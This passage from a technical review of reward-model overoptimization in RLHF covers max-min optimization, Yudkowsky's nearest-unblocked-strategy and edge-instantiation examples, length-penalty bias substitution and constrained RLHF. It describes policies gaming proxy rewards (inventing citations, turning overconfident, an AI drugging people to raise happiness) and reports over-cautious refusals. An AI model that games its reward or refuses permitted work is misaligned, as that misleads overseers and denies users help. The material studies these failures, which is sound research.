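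The correlation needed to guarantee improvement rises quickly as optimization gets stronger. If proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-2 is guaranteed to improve when the correlation is above 0.21. The threshold is 0.67 for best-of-10, 0.93 for best-of-100 and 0.99 for best-of-1,000.

### Where the reference policy never goes

The derivation fails for any behaviour to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Such behaviour doesn't affect the mean, variance or correlation of R, because all three are calculated from averages over the reference policy. The adversary can therefore assign it an arbitrarily low reward without breaking any constraint, so a policy that behaves that way even occasionally has no lower bound on its worst-case reward.

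A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the formula technically applies, but it offers little reassurance. The high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a χ² divergence with more than 570 digits.

The penalty also works only if training can estimate L. In three of the environments, the programs estimate it with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code barely trained this network. In traffic control, its loss stayed near 1.4, about the value for random guessing (2 log 2, or 1.39). With many more updates, the loss fell below 0.2, and the policy trained with ORPO then spent about half as much time in situations that the reference policy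 never reached.

### Results and the cost of caution

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in the same five environments. The true rewards below are in each environment's own units. The worst cases are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero, and leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed:

| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
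|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy has the better worst case in every row, often by a wide margin. But every worst case is negative, so the correlation constraint does not guarantee an improvement over the reference policy in any environment. In traffic control, with r = 0.3, the max-min policy's proxy gain was 3.6 standard deviations. By the formula, its worst case of −268 corresponds to a χ² divergence of about 80,000. The divergence would have to be below 14.5 to guarantee an improvement.

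ORPO with the better-trained discriminator had the best worst-case result on the tomatoes, at −1.09. It spent about three times as long as the max-min policy in situations the reference policy never reached, so max-min would do better if those situations were worse than about −13,000 standard deviations.

Max-min optimization yields less true reward when the proxy is better than the worst case it assumes. In traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot task, the max-min policy's improvement over the reference policy was a quarter to a third smaller than ORPO's. On the chatbot task, it still did better than a policy trained on the average of five reward models, a policy that scored 16.12. In pandemic control, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, but max-min did not.

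Not knowing r is the larger problem. A low r admits more possible rewards and makes the policy more conservative, while a high r makes it rely more on the proxy. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r in each of four environments, and the max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of the 36 cases. In traffic control, it did so only at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4. ORPO beat the reference policy in 15 of 36 cases with penalty weights matched to the same values of r, though those weights covered a narrow range.

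The authors chose the r with the best worst-case return, which can be done without knowing the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, so their advice to start around 0.3 or 0.4 would have failed in two of the four environments. They also suggest estimating r by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, then using the lower end of the confidence interval.

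### Declaring the features of the true reward

A designer who knows more about the true reward can restrict the adversary further. In a second version of the method, the designer declares a set of features, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars, and the true reward must be a weighted sum of them with no negative weights. The adversary chooses the weights.

This also narrows the gap in situations the reference policy never reaches. The adversary can no longer assign arbitrary rewards there, because the same weights apply everywhere and must satisfy the constraints on familiar behaviour. The reference policy still has to vary each feature enough for the data to constrain that feature's weight.

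When the adversary could use only the proxy's own features, this version's worst case was +0.20 in traffic control and +0.65 in pandemic control, compared with −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO. The adversary's weights also show where a policy is most exposed. In traffic control, the largest weight was on the distance between cars for every method except the original ORPO, for which the weight on speed was slightly larger.

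The assurance depends on the list of features being complete. The proxy omitted commute time in traffic control and political cost in pandemic control, though the true rewards include them. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

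## When one feature is constrained, what does the policy exploit instead?

An incomplete list of features is also a problem for reward models. If a designer corrects a reward model for length alone, a policy can still raise its score through any other feature the model rewards. Writers on AI safety predicted this years before anyone measured it in language models.

### Two older conjectures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the problem in two entries for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. One of them, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, is about a system whose objective ranks some action X highest. If the designers add a penalty to exclude X, the system's new best option may be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty.

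In the entry's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to administer heroin. They penalize that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, so it plans to invent a new one. When they penalize all drugging by machines, it plans to pay people to do it. After more patches it behaves well, until it becomes capable enough to alter human brains so that they produce opiates themselves.

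The argument applies when a system searches for whatever best meets a criterion, there are too many options to list, and nobody can define exactly which are valuable. Tic-tac-toe has so few squares that a designer who bans the centre can check every alternative. Chess has an exact definition of winning, so a chess program's designers don't need an endless series of patches. Open-ended replies from a language model have neither advantage. If the conjecture is right, a penalty will work until the system gains new options, and then something close to the old behaviour will return. Good results soon after a patch are therefore weak evidence about how a more capable system will behave. Arbital recommends restricting such systems to approved strategies instead of extending a list of banned ones.

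In *Edge instantiation*, last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky makes the related claim that the highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to be extreme. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. Suppose an AI has to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helpers that do the flooding. A capped objective, worth 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI can still build helpers to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

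When the constraint corrects for length, the two conjectures suggest somewhat different exploits. Under the nearest unblocked strategy, the policy would turn to something similar to length, such as padding that the designer's measure of length doesn't count. Edge instantiation suggests that the policy may push further on any unconstrained feature that raises the score, whether or not it resembles length.

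In the comments on the Arbital entry, a reader named Paul accepts the reasoning but doubts that it matters much. He thinks nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes something and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because it "looks totally doomed". However, developers do train language models this way when they subtract a flat length penalty from a learned score.

A similar effect occurs in image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut, or unintended decision rule, increased its reliance on others. In policy training, however, the policy can exploit other features more even if the reward model's reliance on them doesn't change.

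### Length and confidence

The bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe can be calculated exactly in a simple case. They measure a reward model's linear reliance on a list of features Φ by

g = (E[Φ Φᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ R]

where R is the score and the averages are over the audit distribution. These are regression coefficients, one per feature. Subtracting g₁ · length from the score sets the coefficient of length to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so on the audit distribution the correction seems to affect nothing else.

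Now take two features, length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations from its average in the reference policy's responses. Suppose they follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of −0.5, so that longer replies tend to sound less confident. The reward model credits each with a weight of 1, and β = 1. For a bell curve, the optimal policy's exponential factor only moves the averages. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances and w is the list of weights, the averages move by Σw/β:

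length: 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

confidence: −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0.5

With the length term removed, the weights are 0 on length and 1 on confidence, so length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1.0, twice as much as before. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but longer replies in this example are less confident, so rewarding length had limited the rise in confidence. The variance of the score is still 1, so the change doesn't come from larger scores acting like a smaller β.

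The result depends on the size of the correction and on how the features are correlated:

| Correlation of length and confidence | Weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

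With a correlation of −0.5, a weight of zero on length makes responses shorter than they were before training. Keeping their average length unchanged requires a weight of 0.5. At that weight, the score is uncorrelated with length in the reference policy's responses, although its length coefficient is still positive. A designer who requires "no reliance on length" therefore has to choose between a zero coefficient and a zero correlation, and confidence increases in both cases.

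If longer replies are also more confident, the correction reduces the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. The policy then makes less use of a feature that tends to accompany length, which is the opposite of what the nearest unblocked strategy would suggest. That may be a limitation of the linear model, which scores replies by adding up their features, so blocking one source of reward doesn't make any other source more valuable.

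All the shifts are proportional to 1/β. At β = 0.1, removing the length term moves confidence by 10 standard deviations instead of 5. Real replies could not shift that far, and a real reward model would not stay linear over that range. The KL penalty therefore keeps the policy away from the extremes Yudkowsky describes only if β is large enough.

We can see what happens to true reward by adding a third feature, quality, which the reward model also gives a weight of 1. Removing the length term changes average quality by minus the correlation between length and quality, divided by β. If that correlation is 0.3 and β = 1, quality falls by 0.3. The correction makes replies both more confident and worse, but the added confidence doesn't cause the loss of quality, since confidence doesn't enter the formula.

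### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues compare the optimal policy before and after a correction. They ask whether true reward changed, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed:

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
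| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column counts a change in either direction as redirected pressure. This includes the fall in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0 in the last two rows of the earlier table, which a designer would welcome. Readers therefore need to consider the sign of the change along with the label.

Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too large for the responses the optimized policy writes, in which case subtracting only part of it would help. It can also occur because the feature carried real information about quality, and then even a partial correction does harm. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the optimization with several fractions of the correction to distinguish these causes.

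The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution. In one worked example, the score contains length plus length squared, so it falls with length among very short replies and rises with length among longer ones. The reward model and reference policy stay the same while the audit replies change. When the audit replies have the same average length as the reference policy's, the coefficient of length is 1.0, and subtracting length's contribution lowers true reward by 0.10. When the audit replies are on average 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the coefficient is −1.4, and the same procedure raises true reward by 0.14.

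### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in actual training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points per hundred tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. For each value of λ, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps each.

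They then gave each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. A second language model graded the answers. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned that answer.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
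| Average reply length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Share of correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the replies. At λ = 8 it also made the policies more confident and much less accurate on trivia, while MMLU accuracy was essentially unchanged. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. At λ = 4, the changes other than length were at or near the margin of error. The size of the fall in trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

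Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 with it at λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful substitution, with the policy exploiting confidence instead of length. But 15 of the 19 additional points come from lower accuracy, and only 4 from higher confidence.

The experiment did not test whether this reward model gives higher scores to replies with higher stated confidence. The paper infers that it does from earlier studies, in which reward models favoured confident answers and sometimes ranked a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. A length penalty discourages hedging, since hedges add words. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

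There was also little exploitation of length to redirect, since training without the penalty lengthened replies by only 12 tokens. With λ = 8, replies became 22 tokens shorter than before training, so the policy was under pressure to be brief. In the two-feature example, this is closer to a negative weight on length than to a weight of zero. As in the calculation with quality, accuracy could have fallen because the replies were shorter, and the added confidence could have been a side effect. The stable MMLU result fits that explanation because a one-letter answer can't get any shorter, though trivia answers are also only a few words long.

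Miao and colleagues (2025) reported a different side effect from the same type of penalty. They used PPO and a different reward model to train policies from three language models. The penalized policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not measure whether they were more common than in unpenalized policies. If the effect is real, the feature that policies exploit in place of length depends on the reward model and the policy.

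Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, was another feature the policy might have exploited. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt, so pressure for brevity could favour endorsement. But in the GRPO runs, the policies did not give in to users significantly more or less often. The two tests measure different kinds of sycophancy, and the policy already abandoned most of its correct answers before training, so the rate had limited room to rise.

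### Two published corrections

A constraint on length can also appear to work when the dependence on length has only changed form. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested length calibration and Fein and colleagues' method of removing a length direction from the reward model. They used five reward models for best-of-64 sampling from a one-billion-parameter model, on chat prompts from AlpacaEval and math problems from GSM8K.

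On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the within-prompt correlations and the length-adjusted rate at which the response chosen by the corrected model beat the one chosen by the original model.

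| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after calibration | Win rate after calibration | Correlation after direction removal | Win rate after direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
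| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

Calibration turned the three Skywork models' preference for longer replies into a preference for shorter ones. On GSM8K it shifted preferences the other way, and all five models ended up favouring longer solutions. For the Allen Institute model, the correlation between reward and length on GSM8K rose from 0.030 to 0.146, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Direction removal did better, bringing the correlation closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval and improving the win rate for four of them. On GSM8K its only sizeable gain was for the DeBERTa model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%.

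The within-prompt correlation is a better measure than the pooled one, but neither reliably predicts the win rates. The smallest Skywork model had the strongest within-prompt correlation after calibration, yet its win rate improved. The Allen Institute model had almost no correlation after direction removal, and it had the worst win rate in the table. Most win rates are also within two points of 50%, and the length adjustment may be imperfect.

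This re-test measured no feature other than length, so the losses could come from overcorrection or from a shift to some other feature. The re-test shows that a good pooled figure can hide a failed correction, but it is not direct evidence of bias substitution.

### What 30 works measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and in preference training. Twelve report that the correction raised true reward, measured on the optimized policy's responses. Five show true reward falling in at least one setting. The five include both re-tested corrections, although direction removal raised the win rate with four of its five reward models. The other 13 did not measure true reward on the policy's responses.

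None of the 30 provides enough evidence to confirm a successful mitigation as the taxonomy defines it, which requires showing that true reward rose and that a stated list of other spurious features did not change. None measured the optimized policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. The twelve reported gains are still evidence that corrections can help, but they don't show whether a policy also became more confident or more flattering, and the survey can't show how often that happens.

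### Why a fixed audit can't distinguish the outcomes

More thorough testing on fixed responses would not close this gap. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution alone can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited response. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and measures of reliance.

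Their proof uses length, confidence and quality again, though it does not give the features names. The true reward is quality, and the reward model credits all three features equally. In the audit distribution the features are uncorrelated, so the audit finds coefficients of 1, 1 and 1 before the correction and 0, 1 and 1 after it. The proof then pairs this one reward model with four reference policies. At β = 1, and with 0.1 in place of the paper's unspecified small number, the correction has these effects:

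| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit results are identical in all four cases because the audit contains no information about the reference policy. In the two middle rows, the correction makes the policy less confident, which is an odd example of substitution. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 instead, and the proof still holds.

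The theorem shows only that audits can fail. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with reward models' performance under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Audit scores were useful predictors, but reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

The proof also requires the audit distribution to differ from the distribution of the reference policy's responses. If the audit uses those responses and β is known, an auditor can reweight them by exp(R/β) to estimate what the optimized policy will do. The same change of measure bounds how far a constrained average can drift, and it fails in the same way when optimization is strong. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size to roughly the actual size divided by 1 + χ². For the corrected reward in the two-feature example,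 that divisor is exp(1/β²). At β = 1, a thousand responses give an effective sample size of about 370. At β = 0.1, the divisor is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so no feasible sample would be large enough.

### Measuring the optimized policy

The companion theorem establishes that an evaluator can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the optimized policies. The evaluator trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compares the two policies' average true reward and their average value on every listed spurious feature. This comparison also works for DPO because the comparison requires only the two policies.

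This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by those same averages. It also assumes that the evaluator can measure true reward. The GRPO experiment used trivia accuracy as that measure, but many qualities of open-ended replies can't be checked against an answer key.

In practice, the averages come from limited samples, so a change in any one feature counts as substitution only if it exceeds the margin of error. With a longer list of features, more will exceed that margin by chance. Averages can also hide changes. If a policy becomes overconfident on half of its prompts and equally underconfident on the other half, its average confidence stays the same.

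They recommend testing a corrected reward model by best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two reference policies from different model families. Evaluators should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They should also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because changing the spread acts like changing β.

Such a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. The GRPO experiment also covered just one dataset, one reward model and one small policy model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), whose results Lamparth and colleagues cite, searched the same Skywork reward model for other biases. They tested 17 candidate features and found 10 that the reward model favoured but a stronger language model judged worse. These included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official and triple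 spaces between words. A policy may never learn to exploit these features, but a check of length, confidence and sycophancy would not detect it if it did.

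## Does it help to constrain the policy rather than the reward?

Correcting a reward model changes the scores but leaves the policy free to respond to them in unexpected ways. A designer can instead put the limit on the policy, so that training looks for the highest reward among policies whose own responses stay within the limit. Let C(x, y) be the cost of response y to prompt x, such as its length or a measure of harm, and let b be the highest average cost the designer will accept. The problem is then to maximize

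E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ b

Reinforcement learning researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The limit is an expectation constraint, as in posterior regularization, but the expectation is over responses the policy generates during training rather than over a fixed collection.

### A multiplier that adjusts itself

The usual method trains the policy on R − λC and updates the multiplier after each batch of responses:

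λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost in the batch − b))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it, but never drops below zero.

Suppose again that 1% of the reference policy's responses contain an invented citation. The reward model gives these responses one extra point, all else is equal, and the designer allows up to 2%. If C is 1 for a response with an invented citation and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy's odds of inventing one are (1/99) · exp((1 − λ)/β).

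| KL weight β | Invented citations, no constraint | Invented citations, λ fixed at 0.297 | λ that gives exactly 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2% | 0.297 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 92% | 0.930 |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.986 |

A multiplier fitted at β = 1 is almost useless at β = 0.1. The update rule avoids this problem because it keeps raising λ until the policy's own share of invented citations falls to 2%.

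The rule still requires a way to measure the cost. A program can count tokens, but nobody has a program that measures harm, so C is usually another network trained on human judgments. A policy can then lower its measured cost without doing less harm. If the cost model in this example misses citations to invented court cases, the policy can produce any number of them while the measured average stays at 2%.

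### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a chat model in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels together trained a cost model, with the labels pushing the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

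The original constraint required every reply to have a cost C ≤ 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, so the revised constraint limits the average cost instead and adds an adjustable safety margin.

Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, went through three rounds of this training. Annotators judged 53.08% of its replies harmful before the training and 2.45% after, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Each round after the first added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful replies, and every round used new annotations and newly trained reward and cost models. The adaptive multiplier therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

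A comparison with fixed weights gives more direct evidence for the multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adaptive multiplier.

The cost model agreed with annotators on which of two replies was more harmful only 74% to 76% of the time. It classified replies as safe or unsafe with 96% accuracy in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two, after the harder prompts were added.

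Later work has extended the approach to other settings. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as an open-ended series of exchanges and proves convergence for two algorithms that need no separate reward model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

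### Stopping each reward in time

A constraint on the policy can also target over-optimization directly. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) define a reward's proxy point as the value beyond which raising the reward lowers true quality. They train the policy to reach that value without exceeding it.

Their policy was GPT-2, which wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as informing or asking. They used an average of several other measures of wording and variety as a proxy for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, this quality score rose and then fell. Because the rewards were correlated, the best combination of the two differed from the pair of proxy points found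 separately, so they fitted a surface to the results and took its peak.

In experiments with several constrained objectives, two kept the policy as close as possible to the reference policy. One required each reward to be at least at its proxy point, and the other required each reward to equal it. Both gave better quality than ordinary training with tuned fixed weights, and the one requiring equality did slightly better by the end. A third objective, which maximized both rewards subject to upper limits, did worse, probably because its training was less stable.

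The multiplier for an exact target can become negative, which turns a reward into a penalty once the policy overshoots. The earlier calculation with worked examples required this change of sign when β fell from 1 to 0.1.

The proxy points had to be fairly accurate. Setting the targets 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high brought over-optimization back. Finding the points took ten training runs with repeated measurements of true quality, though another version searched for them during a single run. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version needs some access to the true objective, which designers usually lack.

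A later test was less favourable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained Alpaca-7B against three small reward models and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to measure true quality. The constraint held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. This can happen because policies with the same average proxy reward can differ widely in quality.

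The reward models were also least reliable on the responses that training made more common. Dai, Chen and colleagues separated responses that used only word choices typical of the reward model's training data from those with at least one atypical choice. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons in the first group and 58.10% in the second. Their method gives atypical choices the lowest possible value and does not cap the proxy reward. In their experiments the gold reward then rose along with the proxy, so for that reward model it was more useful to know where the scores were reliable than to know how high they should go.

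### Multipliers that do not settle

Dai, Chen and colleagues also found that the adaptive multiplier made training unstable. The citation example suggests one reason. If λ is 0.1 too low at β = 1, the share of invented citations is 2.2% instead of 2%. At β = 0.02, the same error raises the share to 75%. The multiplier therefore has to be much more precise when optimization is strong, and the update rule has to find it from noisy batches while the policy is changing.

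Another reason is that the policy and the multiplier keep adjusting to each other's changes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game in which one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players take small steps, they circle that point and slowly drift away from it. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by 64% in 100 steps, though their average position over the whole run can still approach it.

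Guarantees for the standard method apply to the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas developers release the last one. Li, Ju and Shroff propose a method that updates both the policy and the multiplier by predicting the next step and then correcting it. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one that satisfies the constraints, if training can choose any probability distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up near that best policy, at a distance that depends on the network's limitations and training errors.

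### When safe replies pay for unsafe ones

Even with an accurate multiplier and an accurate cost model, a limit on average cost can allow unsafe replies. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example with two prompts, the reply to one has a cost of −10 and the reply to the other has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe.

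Training on R − λC even encourages such trade-offs. Lowering the cost of an already safe reply from −5 to −10 raises the objective as much as lowering the cost of an unsafe reply from +5 to 0. The policy can therefore satisfy the limit by making refusals more emphatic, if that is easier than fixing harmful answers.

To test whether this happens in practice, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which the starting model already met the average limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make the model safer. In related runs, each repeated with five random seeds, about a third of replies in each batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training.

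Their alternative replaces the cost with max(C, 0), which is zero for every safe reply. In the two-prompt example, the average becomes 2.5, so the violation is visible. Requiring this average to be zero is the same as requiring every reply to be safe, because non-negative numbers average zero only if they are all zero. During training, every reply counts towards the reward, but only unsafe replies count towards the penalty.

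With a per-reply constraint, each update adds a multiple of the average of max(C, 0) to the multiplier λ. That average is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. A language model always gives unsafe replies some probability, so λ would keep growing unless it was capped. Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 in one experiment and 80 in another, so in practice the constraint is a strong penalty and doesn't guarantee that every reply is safe.

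| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe replies, by cost model | Safe replies, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Per-reply penalty | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
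| Llama 3.2 3B | Per-reply penalty | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

For both models, the per-reply penalty produced more safe replies and a higher reward than Safe RLHF. The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear example of compensation, since its average cost was far below zero even though nearly a quarter of its replies were unsafe.

The two safety columns are not directly comparable. The first comes from the same cost model that supplied the training signal, so a policy that learned to exploit that model would look safe. GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, many designed to provoke harmful replies, which may explain its lower figures. It still ranked the methods in the same order, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is less certain. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the changed cost, but in the Llama experiment they also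 used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for their own method.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs. The policy may not exceed any cost level more often than the reference policy does. This prevents many very safe replies from offsetting a few very harmful ones. But the constraint is only as strict as the reference policy is safe. If Alpaca-7B were the reference, this constraint alone would allow 56% of replies to be unsafe.

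### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend enforcing safety on average. They argue that enforcing it on every sample means optimizing against the worst violation among all possible replies, which they call "brittle". A single reply can then dominate training, even if the cost model scored it wrongly. Peng and colleagues' penalty is milder because it still averages the violations, but it can also penalize safe replies that the cost model wrongly scores as unsafe.

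Pandit and colleagues maximize

E[R] − λ · max(0, E[C] − b)

with the usual KL penalty and a fixed λ. Fixed multipliers failed in the citation example, but this penalty switches off once the average is within the limit, so a λ that is too large does not push the policy past it. The slack penalty in posterior regularization works in the same way. In the citation example, λ = 1 would hold invented citations to 2% at every β in the table, because the multiplier needed there is always below 1.

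They prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible absolute value of a reward, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and has at least as high a reward as the best policy that meets the limit exactly. Breaking the limit improves the objective only if the extra reward exceeds λ times the violation, and the extra reward is bounded. If rewards can be negative, the extra reward can be as large as 2 · R_max, so λ must be twice as large as the theorem states. They used a moderate λ in their experiments without calculating R_max, so the theorem does not guarantee these bounds for the models they trained.

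This penalty averages the costs before taking the maximum, so safe replies can offset unsafe ones. Costs of −10 and +5, for example, give a penalty of zero. However, Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model to a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, so safe replies can offset very little. If the average is at most 0.1, no more than a fifth of replies can score 0.5 or higher. Much of the compensation that Peng and colleagues found came from costs that could fall far below zero, and a bounded cost removes that part without a constraint on every reply.

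They had a second reason for replacing the cost model. Five replies to a prompt yield five safety labels but ten comparisons, and each comparison pushes one reply's cost above another's, even if both replies are safe. They construct a case where the comparisons push a safe reply's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model also seemed to react to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score to a reply that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it.

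Their classifier agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time, and people preferred the resulting policy to existing alternatives in about 60% of comparisons. That preference alone doesn't show whether the penalty or the cost model made the difference. The classifier also has a drawback for users, because any information with a possible malicious use is labeled unsafe in its training data, whatever the user intends.

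### A test before release

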